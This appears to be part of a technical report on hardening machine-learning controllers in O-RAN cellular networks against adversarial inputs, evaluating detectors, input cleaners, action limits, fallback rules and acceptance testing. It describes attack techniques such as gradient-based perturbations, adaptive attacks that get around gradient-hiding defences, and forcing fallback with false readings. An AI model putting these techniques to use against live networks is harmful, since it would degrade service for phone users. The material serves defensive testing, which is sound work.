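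Khan and colleagues tested a variational autoencoder with a beam predictor that reads 13 power measurements. The autoencoder compresses the input into a range of likely values, draws a random sample from that range and reconstructs the measurements from the sample. They also tested retraining the predictor together with the autoencoder. The table shows how often the predictor chose the best of 128 beams. Without an attack, it did so 90.3 percent of the time.

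| Attacker's knowledge | Perturbation-to-signal ratio | No defence | Cleaning | Cleaning and retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictor | −20 dB | 79.5% | 85.2% | 90.2% |
| Predictor | −10 dB | 45.5% | 83.2% | 87.4% |
| Predictor | 0 dB | 4.7% | 72.4% | 85.4% |
| Surrogate only | −20 dB | 81.8% | 87.3% | 91.5% |
| Surrogate only | −10 dB | 47.8% | 87.5% | 89.8% |
| Surrogate only | 0 dB | 7.2% | 87.3% | 87.9% |

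At 0 dB, the perturbation is as large as the measurements. An attacker who can make changes that large could often replace a phone's readings with those of a phone in another beam, and no autoencoder could detect the substitution. The high accuracy in the last column therefore probably means that the autoencoder learned to undo this particular attack, which takes a single step along the predictor's gradient.

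Neither study tested an attacker who knows about the autoencoder. Sahay and colleagues consider such an attacker unrealistic because outsiders rarely know every processing step in a base station. They also cite image-recognition work in which cleaning the input failed as a defence. A tester who has both the autoencoder and the controller could easily run an adaptive attack by computing the gradient through the two together. For the variational version, the tester would average the gradient over several random samples.

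### Detecting reports that do not fit

A detector leaves measurements unchanged and raises an alarm if any look suspicious. Aizikovich and colleagues developed MARRS to detect cells that send false reports, as in their APATE attack. MARRS reconstructs each cell's reports over a window of successive reports, using context from the other cells. If a cell reports excellent service while its neighbours' reports suggest a crowded area, the reconstruction should differ from what the cell reported. MARRS raises an alarm when the difference exceeds a threshold.

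In a simulation with 6 cells and 50 devices, the MARRS detector caught every malicious window (a recall of 1), and 95.8% of its alarms were real (a precision of 0.958). Its accuracy was 0.992. Aizikovich and colleagues chose the threshold that best balanced precision and recall, so the same threshold may do less well on new data.

A recall of 1 means that every error was a false alarm. Errors made up 0.8 percent of all windows and 4.2 percent of alarms, so alarms made up about 19 percent of windows. Roughly 18 percent of the windows were malicious and 82 percent honest. The false-alarm rate on honest windows was therefore

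0.008 / 0.82 ≈ 0.0098

or about 1 percent.

Malicious windows would probably be much rarer in a live network. If one window in a thousand were malicious, then among 100,000 windows MARRS would catch all 100 malicious ones and raise about 980 false alarms on the 99,900 benign ones. About 9 percent of the alarms (100 of 1,080) would be real. In a network of 1,000 cells with one window per cell per minute, the operator would get around 14,000 false alarms a day.

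Requiring several suspicious windows before raising an alarm can greatly reduce the number of false alarms. If false alarms occur independently, the chance of three in a row is 0.0098³, or about one in a million, so the 100,000 windows would produce an average of 0.1 false alarms. Requiring two suspicious windows out of three would produce about 29 false alarms, and 78 percent of all alarms would be real if the attack lasted long enough to be caught.

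False alarms in a real network are unlikely to be independent. When a concert ends, unusual traffic may persist for many windows, and voting would not remove the resulting alarms. Aizikovich and colleagues reported a precision of 1 with voting, but a simulation of six cells cannot establish a false-alarm rate as low as one in a million.

Voting also gives the attacker more time. If windows last one second and do not overlap, waiting for three flagged windows in a row adds two seconds to the detection time. An xApp that decides every 100 milliseconds makes 20 more decisions in that time. An attacker who falsifies two windows and leaves every third one unaltered would never trigger the three-in-a-row rule, although a two-out-of-three rule would catch this pattern.

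Alimohammadi and colleagues reported far fewer false alarms with a detector that examines ten successive records of a phone's throughput, resource blocks and packet counts. On emulated telemetry, it detected 98 to 99 percent of false records and flagged 0.01 to 0.02 percent of genuine ones. If one record in a thousand were false, between 83 and 91 percent of the detector's alarms would be correct.

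Those figures probably overstate how well the detector would work in a live network. The emulator did not model radio propagation, so unaltered telemetry may have varied less than it does outdoors. The attack multiplied the readings by 1.2 to 1.5, and the detector had trained on the same kind of attack. An attacker who used the controller's gradient could make smaller changes, and only to the most influential values.

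Processing time could also limit the detector. The detector and message inspection together delayed the data by 7 milliseconds for 50 phones and 77 milliseconds for 500. If the delay keeps growing in proportion, it would take up more than three quarters of a one-second cycle with 5,000 phones. The operator could shorten the delay by processing records in parallel or switching to a faster model. The fastest model in the comparison took 0.05 milliseconds per record instead of 0.15, but raised more false alarms.

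The detector's position also matters. Alimohammadi and colleagues assume that the RIC is trustworthy, so their detector checks reports as they arrive and stores the accepted ones in a database for other xApps. A malicious xApp that can write to this database can alter a report after the check.

Kakani, Habibi and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating ML-Driven Adversarial Attacks on xApps Using Dynamic Defense Mechanisms*, placed a malicious xApp on an open-source O-RAN testbed, where it altered performance figures in real time to mislead a detection xApp. The Carlini-Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest change that alters the output, lowered the detection xApp's accuracy from 92 to 16 percent. The basic iterative method lowered it to about 10 percent.

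The defence runs in a separate xApp. It looks for unusual sequences of readings, compares the outputs of several neural networks and applies gradient-based tests for inputs that look adversarial. The comparison can help because a perturbation made for one network may not mislead all the others. Accuracy recovered to as much as 84 percent under the first attack and 93 percent under the second. Both are general-purpose attacks, not designed to evade this defence. Accuracy also does not give the false-alarm rate, so an operator cannot use these results to predict how many alarms would be real.

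Phones need separate checks because an attacker may control many of them. *From Telemetry to Intelligence* (2026), a survey of O-RAN data, describes a proposed pipeline in which one xApp estimates each phone's risk, another looks for misbehaviour, and an rApp manages the response.

Responding to an alarm can cause harm. Alimohammadi and colleagues' example policy drops suspicious records and, if the deviation is large, blocks the cell that sent them. An intermediary could make an honest cell's reports look grossly false so that the RIC blocks that cell.

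### Limiting what the controller can do

Limits on a controller's actions can reduce the harm even if nobody notices the altered input. A rate limit, for example, restricts how quickly the controller can change the network. In the earlier example, an attacker steered 15 extra phones to a cell that served 10, and each phone's rate fell from 30 to 12 Mbit/s. If the controller may add only two phones a second, moving all 15 takes about eight seconds. A detector that needs three seconds would raise the alarm after six phones have moved, when each phone still gets almost 19 Mbit/s.

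A rate limit also slows useful responses, for example when thousands of people leave a stadium. The operator could exempt phones that are about to lose their connection, but an attacker could then get around the limit by making a phone's current cell appear weak.

A veto can stop an energy-saving rApp from switching off a busy cell. If the veto blocks any switch-off when the load reading is above 40 percent, an attacker would have to lower the reading of a cell at 80 percent load by at least 40 percentage points. If ε = 0.3 in the experiment by Gajjar and colleagues corresponds to 30 percentage points, the veto would keep every cell above 70 percent load switched on against perturbations of that size. The veto works best inside the base station, which counts its own resource blocks and does not need the RIC's database.

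Some limits need no measurement. In Sahay and colleagues' experiment, for example, scaling down any power allocation above 500 mW would remove every violation without an autoencoder, though the power might still go to the wrong users.

These limits are engineering advice, but researchers have tested similar ones for safety without an attacker. A shield is software that checks each proposed action and blocks or replaces unsafe ones. *Safe RAN control* (2021) describes a shield that blocks a change to an antenna if the chance of breaking a rule is at least 10 percent. It reduced the number of unsafe states by about a third, from 994 to 639. *A Safe Reinforcement Learning Architecture for Antenna Tilt Optimisation* (2020) uses a shield that can choose between actions from learned controllers and actions from fixed rules. Lu and colleagues describe SafeSlice, a slicing controller that uses a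 learned estimate of how unsafe an allocation is to replace unsafe allocations with ones it considers safe.

A controller can also check the result after acting. *SlicePlanner* (2026) checks an allocation against service guarantees, applies it, and restores the previous allocation if the result is unsatisfactory. In simulations, it had the fewest violations and recovered fastest from traffic spikes among the methods compared. However, an attacker who can falsify the measurements taken afterwards may make a good allocation look bad, causing the controller to reverse it.

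### Cross-checking independent measurements

Most of these limits depend on some measurement being correct. If one source reports a cell's load as 40 percent and another reports 90 percent, a monitor cannot determine which is false. With three independent sources, it can reject one false value by majority vote. In this simple case, a monitor needs 2q + 1 sources to withstand q false ones.

*Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (Al-Eryani, 2026) extended this reasoning to networks in which one cell's load affects its neighbours over time. The model has six cells in a ring, six load estimates from phones' reports, and two counters inside the base stations that phones cannot forge. The monitor could withstand one false estimate with these two counters, and false values in all six estimates with a third.

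The monitor could withstand two false estimates when the two counters were neighbours, but only one when they were on opposite sides of the ring. Al-Eryani warns that another network might give the opposite result. The calculation also excludes a compromised base station, which could forge its own counters. To check a cell that may be malicious, an operator would need outside evidence, such as phones' measurements or the core network's record of traffic sent to the cell.

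### What fallback costs and who can trigger it

Fallback hands control to a simpler rule when a monitor detects danger. *OnSlicing* (2021) switches to such a rule when the learned controller seems likely to break a service guarantee. It kept the average rate of violations at zero while the controller was learning, with spikes of at most 1 percent. Versions without the full switching mechanism had many more violations. The mechanism relies on a prediction of how the simpler rule would perform, which may be inaccurate in unfamiliar conditions. The experiment did not include an attacker.

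Al-Eryani tested monitors against an attack that made a safe and an unsafe load pattern produce identical readings. A monitor that used only the safe pattern never switched, and the load reached 52.9, where 1 means overload. A real cell's load cannot grow this far, but the linear model has no upper limit. A monitor that checked every load pattern consistent with the readings switched at step 13, and the load peaked at 0.58. The attacker can still force the switch at will by driving the load towards the monitor's limit.

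An attacker can benefit from forcing the switch to the fallback rule if that rule is much weaker than the controller. In the handover study by Balakrishnan and colleagues, switching from the learned controller to the strongest-signal rule would lower the coverage rate by 35 percent, from about 0.31 to 0.20 Gbit/s. The white-box attack at 9 dB lowered it by only 13 percent, so an operator who responded to that attack by switching would make service worse. The only reported loss larger than the loss from switching was 48 percent, which occurred when the attacker directly edited the model's inputs.

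False alarms also reduce coverage. Suppose a detector with a false-alarm rate of 0.98 percent switches the network to the rule for 60 windows after each alarm. Without any attack, an average of 102 windows pass before a false alarm, so the network spends 60 out of every 162 windows, or 37 percent of the time, on the rule. The average coverage rate falls by 13 percent, as much as under the 9 dB attack.

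An attacker who wants to harm users could therefore send crude false readings that are certain to trigger the alarm, without needing a surrogate model or gradient. The operator of a crowded cell with a strong signal might also profit from triggering the alarm if it earns money for each phone it serves. A controller that considers load would send the cell few new phones, but the strongest-signal rule used as a fallback would send many, so triggering fallback could earn the operator more than deceiving the controller.

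Limiting fallback to the cells or phones that an alarm concerns is a sensible precaution. If the alarm is brief and the phone has not moved far, keeping the last trusted decision may do less harm than applying the fallback rule. The rule should also use measurements that the alarm does not call into question. For example, the strongest-signal rule can replace a controller that received false load figures, but if the attacker has altered RSRP, the rule uses the same false values as the controller.

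*Agentic AI-RAN* (2026) illustrates how a safeguard against ordinary errors can fail under attack. Its controller compares live measurements with a digital twin, a simulated copy of the network. If they differ too much, it makes smaller changes, applies stricter limits and relies only on live measurements. This is reasonable when the digital twin is out of date, but if an attacker has altered the live measurements, the controller stops using the twin that could expose the attack.

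A tester should run a separate attack designed to trigger the safeguards as often as possible, and measure how long the network spends in fallback and what coverage rate users get during that time.

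## Deciding whether a hardened controller can go live

A reviewer who did not build the controller needs enough evidence to repeat its tests: the threat model with a budget for every input, the exact model version with its safeguards, the attack code, and the results of every attack the testers tried, including those that failed. A single robustness score is of little use. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) describes such scores as particularly sensitive to the attack's settings. Many models that had seemed reliable did much worse under AutoAttack, a set of complementary attacks that needs no tuning.

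### Setting limits before testing

The operator should decide what counts as a pass before anyone sees a result, and express it in measures of service to users. There is no official number to copy. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the taxonomy published by the US standards agency NIST, make no recommendation on acceptable risk because it depends on the application. For a handover xApp that decides every 100 milliseconds, the limits might look like this (the numbers are only illustrations):

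| Measure | Condition | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage rate | No attack | At least 98% of the current controller's |
| Coverage rate | Worst attack in the threat model | At least 0.25 Gbit/s |
| Radio link failures per phone per hour | Worst attack | No more than under the ordinary handover rule, attacked equally hard |
| Decision time, 99.9th percentile | Busiest hour | 80 ms |
| Time in fallback | No attack | Less than 1% |

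The cell-assignment xApp of Balakrishnan and colleagues shows why the limit should be set before testing. Its coverage rate was about 0.31 Gbit/s without an attack and 0.27 under the 9 dB white-box attack, which passes. When the attacker could shift the readings of 20 devices by up to 20 dB, the rate fell to 0.24, which fails. Someone who set the limit after seeing these results could choose 0.24, or decide that 20 dB was unrealistic. If the controller fails and its developers change it, they need new test runs, because they have already used the old ones to tune it.

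### Adaptive attacks

An adaptive attack, which targets the complete system including the defence, is the most important item in the file because defences have often passed their developers' tests and then failed when others tested them. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine image-recognition defences from one conference. Seven relied on hiding the gradient from the attacker, and new attacks defeated six of those completely and one partly. Two years later, *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) described attacks that got past 13 more, although nearly all the developers had run adaptive attacks of their own. Many had reused an attack designed for a different defence.

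A defence can easily hide the gradient by accident. Suppose it rounds each RSRP reading to the nearest 5 dB before the model reads it. Most tiny changes leave the rounded value as it was, so the gradient is zero and PGD never changes the reading. The model is still vulnerable, because −97.4 dBm rounds to −95 and −97.6 rounds to −100, so a change of 0.2 dB can shift the model's input by 5 dB. Athalye and colleagues apply the rounding normally when calculating the decision, but calculate the gradient as if rounding left the reading unchanged. For defences that add random noise, the tester averages the gradient over many random draws, a method called expectation over transformation.

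Even an undefended model can lack a usable gradient. In *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), classifiers for voting ballots were often so confident that their gradients rounded to zero. A different loss function solved the problem.

Athalye and colleagues list five signs of a hidden gradient. Each can also have a harmless cause in a cellular test:

| Sign | Why it is suspicious | Harmless cause to rule out |
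|---|---|---|
| One step of FGSM does more harm than many steps of PGD | More steps should find a change at least as bad | The slower attack missed the loop's deadline |
| An attack through a surrogate beats a direct one | Knowing the model should never be a handicap | The direct attack had too few steps or restarts |
| Random noise finds failures that the gradient attack misses | The gradient attack should find them more easily | The noise was larger or reached more inputs |
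| A larger budget does no more harm | It includes every change the smaller budget allowed | The attack aims at one particular decision |
| Some decisions survive an unlimited budget | The attacker could substitute any input | The attacker controls too few inputs |

The DenseNet-based attack by Gajjar and colleagues on the power-saving rApp shows that the fourth sign can mislead. At ε = 0.2, its success rate in forcing a chosen output fell to zero, but the share of inputs with any wrong output rose from 16.6 to 23.2 percent. The white-box attack improved on both measures at every budget, so the surrogate probably caused the drop to zero.

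A defence that shows none of the five signs may still not be robust. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) examines one such defence, which adds noise inside an image classifier. In one version, the noise appeared to raise accuracy under PGD from 50.9 to 63.4 percent. When the attack averaged 25 noisy gradients per step, accuracy fell to 48 percent, lower than without the defence.

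Good adaptive attacks can also provide evidence that a defence works. *Keep It Real* (2025) tested image-compression models as input cleaners. One model resisted attacks that used its own gradients but failed against black-box attacks and attacks that used surrogate gradients. Another was strongly robust against all of these, which is much better evidence than resisting PGD alone.

The reviewer should test a hardened controller by attacking the input cleaner, the detector and the model together, with a goal such as lowering the coverage rate. Tramèr and colleagues advise starting with a simple attack and trying several search methods. They also found that adding a defence to adversarial training often made a model less robust than adversarial training alone, so the reviewer should ask for results with each safeguard switched off in turn. The test should also include crude attacks, such as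 replaying an old measurement. Vassilev and colleagues cite a study of a commercial phishing detector in which real attackers cropped, masked or blurred images instead of optimising perturbations.

### What 300 clean trials can show

Suppose the controller meets every limit in 300 independent trials. If its true failure rate were p, the chance of seeing no failure would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰. Setting this equal to 5 percent gives

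p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

so a failure rate of about 1 percent is still possible at 95 percent confidence. A loop that decides every 100 milliseconds makes 864,000 decisions a day, and 1 percent of them is 8,640. (This treats each trial as one decision and assumes that the attack lasts all day. In a one-hour attack, the figure would be 360.) Lowering the bound to one bad decision a day would take about 2.6 million independent trials without a failure.

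Independent trials are hard to get. Three hundred consecutive decisions cover only 30 seconds, with nearly the same phones in nearly the same places, and may provide little more evidence than one trial. Testers should count separate runs with new positions, traffic and fading, and calculate the bound for each important condition. If only 20 of the 300 trials took place at the busiest hour, the failure rate at that hour could still be 14 percent.

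The bound does not cover conditions or attacks outside the sample, and more trials of the same attack narrow it for that attack only. Each trial with PGD at 9 dB is a random draw from the simulator's traffic and radio conditions, but a real attacker does not choose methods at random and will keep using one that works. *Auto-ART* (2026) describes a benchmark that tested 16 models against nine attacks at 20 strengths each. The models' worst-case accuracy was below random guessing, even where their average had improved. A reviewer should therefore read the result for each attack separately and base the decision on the worst one.

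### What the protection costs

Delay is the easiest drawback of hardening to check. Chiejina and colleagues' counter-based interference detector and Alimohammadi and colleagues' telemetry checks would together take about 63 milliseconds with 50 phones but 133 with 500, which is too long for a 100-millisecond loop. The two systems ran on different equipment, so the sum is only a rough guide. The reviewer should look at the slowest decisions under full load, since even a 0.1 percent rate of late decisions means 864 a day, and ask what the controller does when it misses a deadline.

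Hardening can also make a controller worse in normal operation. In Popovic and colleagues' experiments, doubling the training budget lowered an ordinary classifier's accuracy on unaltered images from 82.9 to 78.1 percent. Vassilev and colleagues recommend comparing defences on normal and attacked performance together. Suppose controller A achieves a coverage rate of 0.30 Gbit/s normally and 0.26 under attack, B 0.29 and 0.25, and C 0.28 and 0.28. The operator can reject B because A is better on both. The choice between A and C depends on the limits the operator set in advance.

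Energy has received much less attention. In *The energetic cost of mitigating AI attacks in cellular networks*, Losada, Luo-Chen and colleagues (2026) measured the energy used by a defence against poisoned training data. The defence divides the data into k parts, trains a separate model on each, and combines their answers, so a poisoned sample can directly affect only one model. They tested it on desktop computers with ResNet-32, an image-recognition network, and CIFAR-10, a standard set of 60,000 small pictures.

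With 15 parts, accuracy stayed around 80 percent as the share of poisoned data rose from 5 to 40 percent. The attack's targeted errors stayed below 1 percent until 15 percent of the data was poisoned, but reached 28 percent when 40 percent was poisoned. The amount of poisoned data had no clear effect on energy use, but increasing the number of parts from 15 to 500 raised it by over 200 watt-hours, or more than 10 percent. Accuracy with 500 parts was only about 50 percent.

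The 10 percent figure compares two settings of the same defence. Losada and colleagues give no energy figure for an undefended model, so we can't tell from their result how much energy the defence adds. They did not measure delay, use cellular data or test perturbations of a model in operation. For a small controller, the training energy may hardly matter, since an extra 200 watt-hours every week is about 10 kilowatt-hours a year. Running 15 models for every decision could matter more, because 864,000 decisions a day would then need almost 13 million model runs. An operator should measure both on its own hardware.

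Losada and colleagues also warn that a defence's pattern of energy use could reveal it to an attacker, and recommend masking that pattern.

### Releasing it in stages

A staged release exposes more users only after the previous stage has met its limits:

1. In offline replay, the controller reads recorded telemetry and altered copies of it. This quickly reveals changed decisions, but not their consequences, because the recorded network followed another controller's orders.
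2. An emulator carries out the decisions and generates the next measurements. The worst-case attacks belong here or in a closed laboratory, where no customer can lose service. Keysight's RICTest, which Gajjar and colleagues used, is a commercial example.
3. In shadow operation, the controller reads live telemetry and records its decisions, but the network does not carry them out. One week yields about six million decisions, useful for measuring delay and false alarms under real traffic.
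4. The controller then runs a few cells, with strict limits on its actions. The operator compares them with similar cells and also watches their neighbours, which may receive the phones it moves away.

The last two stages test ordinary operation. A quiet month on live cells is weak evidence of robustness if nobody attacked them.

Before the controller goes live in its first cell, the operator should decide which readings trigger a rollback and rehearse the rollback. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) requires a tested recovery plan and recommends being able to restore a known good state. The previous model is not always a good state because it may lack the hardening, so a fixed fallback rule may be safer after a suspected attack.

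Retraining changes a controller's weights, and therefore which perturbation does the most damage. Replaying old perturbations against the new model is a useful quick check, but it doesn't replace a new search. ETSI recommends treating a major update as a new version and testing it again. Even a small retraining can move the point at which a controller switches cells, so it is better to repeat at least the main attacks every time. A controller that learns continuously needs frozen versions for approval, because otherwise the model in use will differ from the one tested.

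A change in access can also invalidate the approval. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) notes that adversarial training does not carry over from one threat model to another. A controller that withstands false reports from phones therefore needs new tests if another xApp gains permission to write to its inputs.

### What rules and guidance require

The most specific requirements come from the O-RAN ALLIANCE, the industry body behind the architecture. Its security update (O-RAN ALLIANCE, 2026) lists adversarial training, model distillation, robust models and the hiding of energy and delay patterns among its mandatory requirements, and refers to version 14.0 of its specification, from February 2026, for the details. The list itself doesn't set a perturbation budget or a limit on lost service. A supplier could cite a distilled model as evidence of robustness even though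 a surrogate attack defeats it, so the reviewer still needs the test results.

ETSI's *O-RAN Security Requirements and Controls Specifications* (2025) reproduces version 9.1 of the O-RAN Alliance's specification, so a contract should state which version applies. The alliance is also setting up a certification programme with the mobile industry association GSMA. The product specifications the alliance planned to develop in 2026 cover the radio unit, the distributed unit and the management platform, but not the near-real-time RIC that hosts xApps.

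Software is also required to handle unexpected inputs without failing. Fuzzing, which feeds a program large numbers of malformed messages, is a good way to check this. It found 18 of the 20 catalogued vulnerabilities that Villa and colleagues traced to research papers. These are ordinary software faults, which a search for adversarial perturbations would miss.

3GPP's definitions of handover failure and retainability are useful for writing acceptance limits, but they do not specify how much an attack may worsen either metric.

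ETSI's AI security standard requires developers to test a system as part of a security assessment before releasing it, and operators to test it before deployment. It recommends independent testers but does not require them. The standard took effect as a European Standard in December 2025, and national bodies had until the end of September 2026 to publish it. NIST's voluntary guidance advises people who propose a defence to try to break it themselves.

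The EU AI Act applies its strictest duties to high-risk systems, which include safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure. These systems need appropriate protection against inputs designed to cause mistakes. A scheduler that only raises throughput is probably not a safety component, but a controller meant to protect people or the physical network might be. The operator therefore needs a legal assessment of each intended use. ETSI notes that under the Act a developer can be a "provider" and an operator a "deployer", and that an operator who changes the system can also become a provider. An operator that retrains a vendor's controller should therefore find out whether it has taken on the vendor's legal duties.
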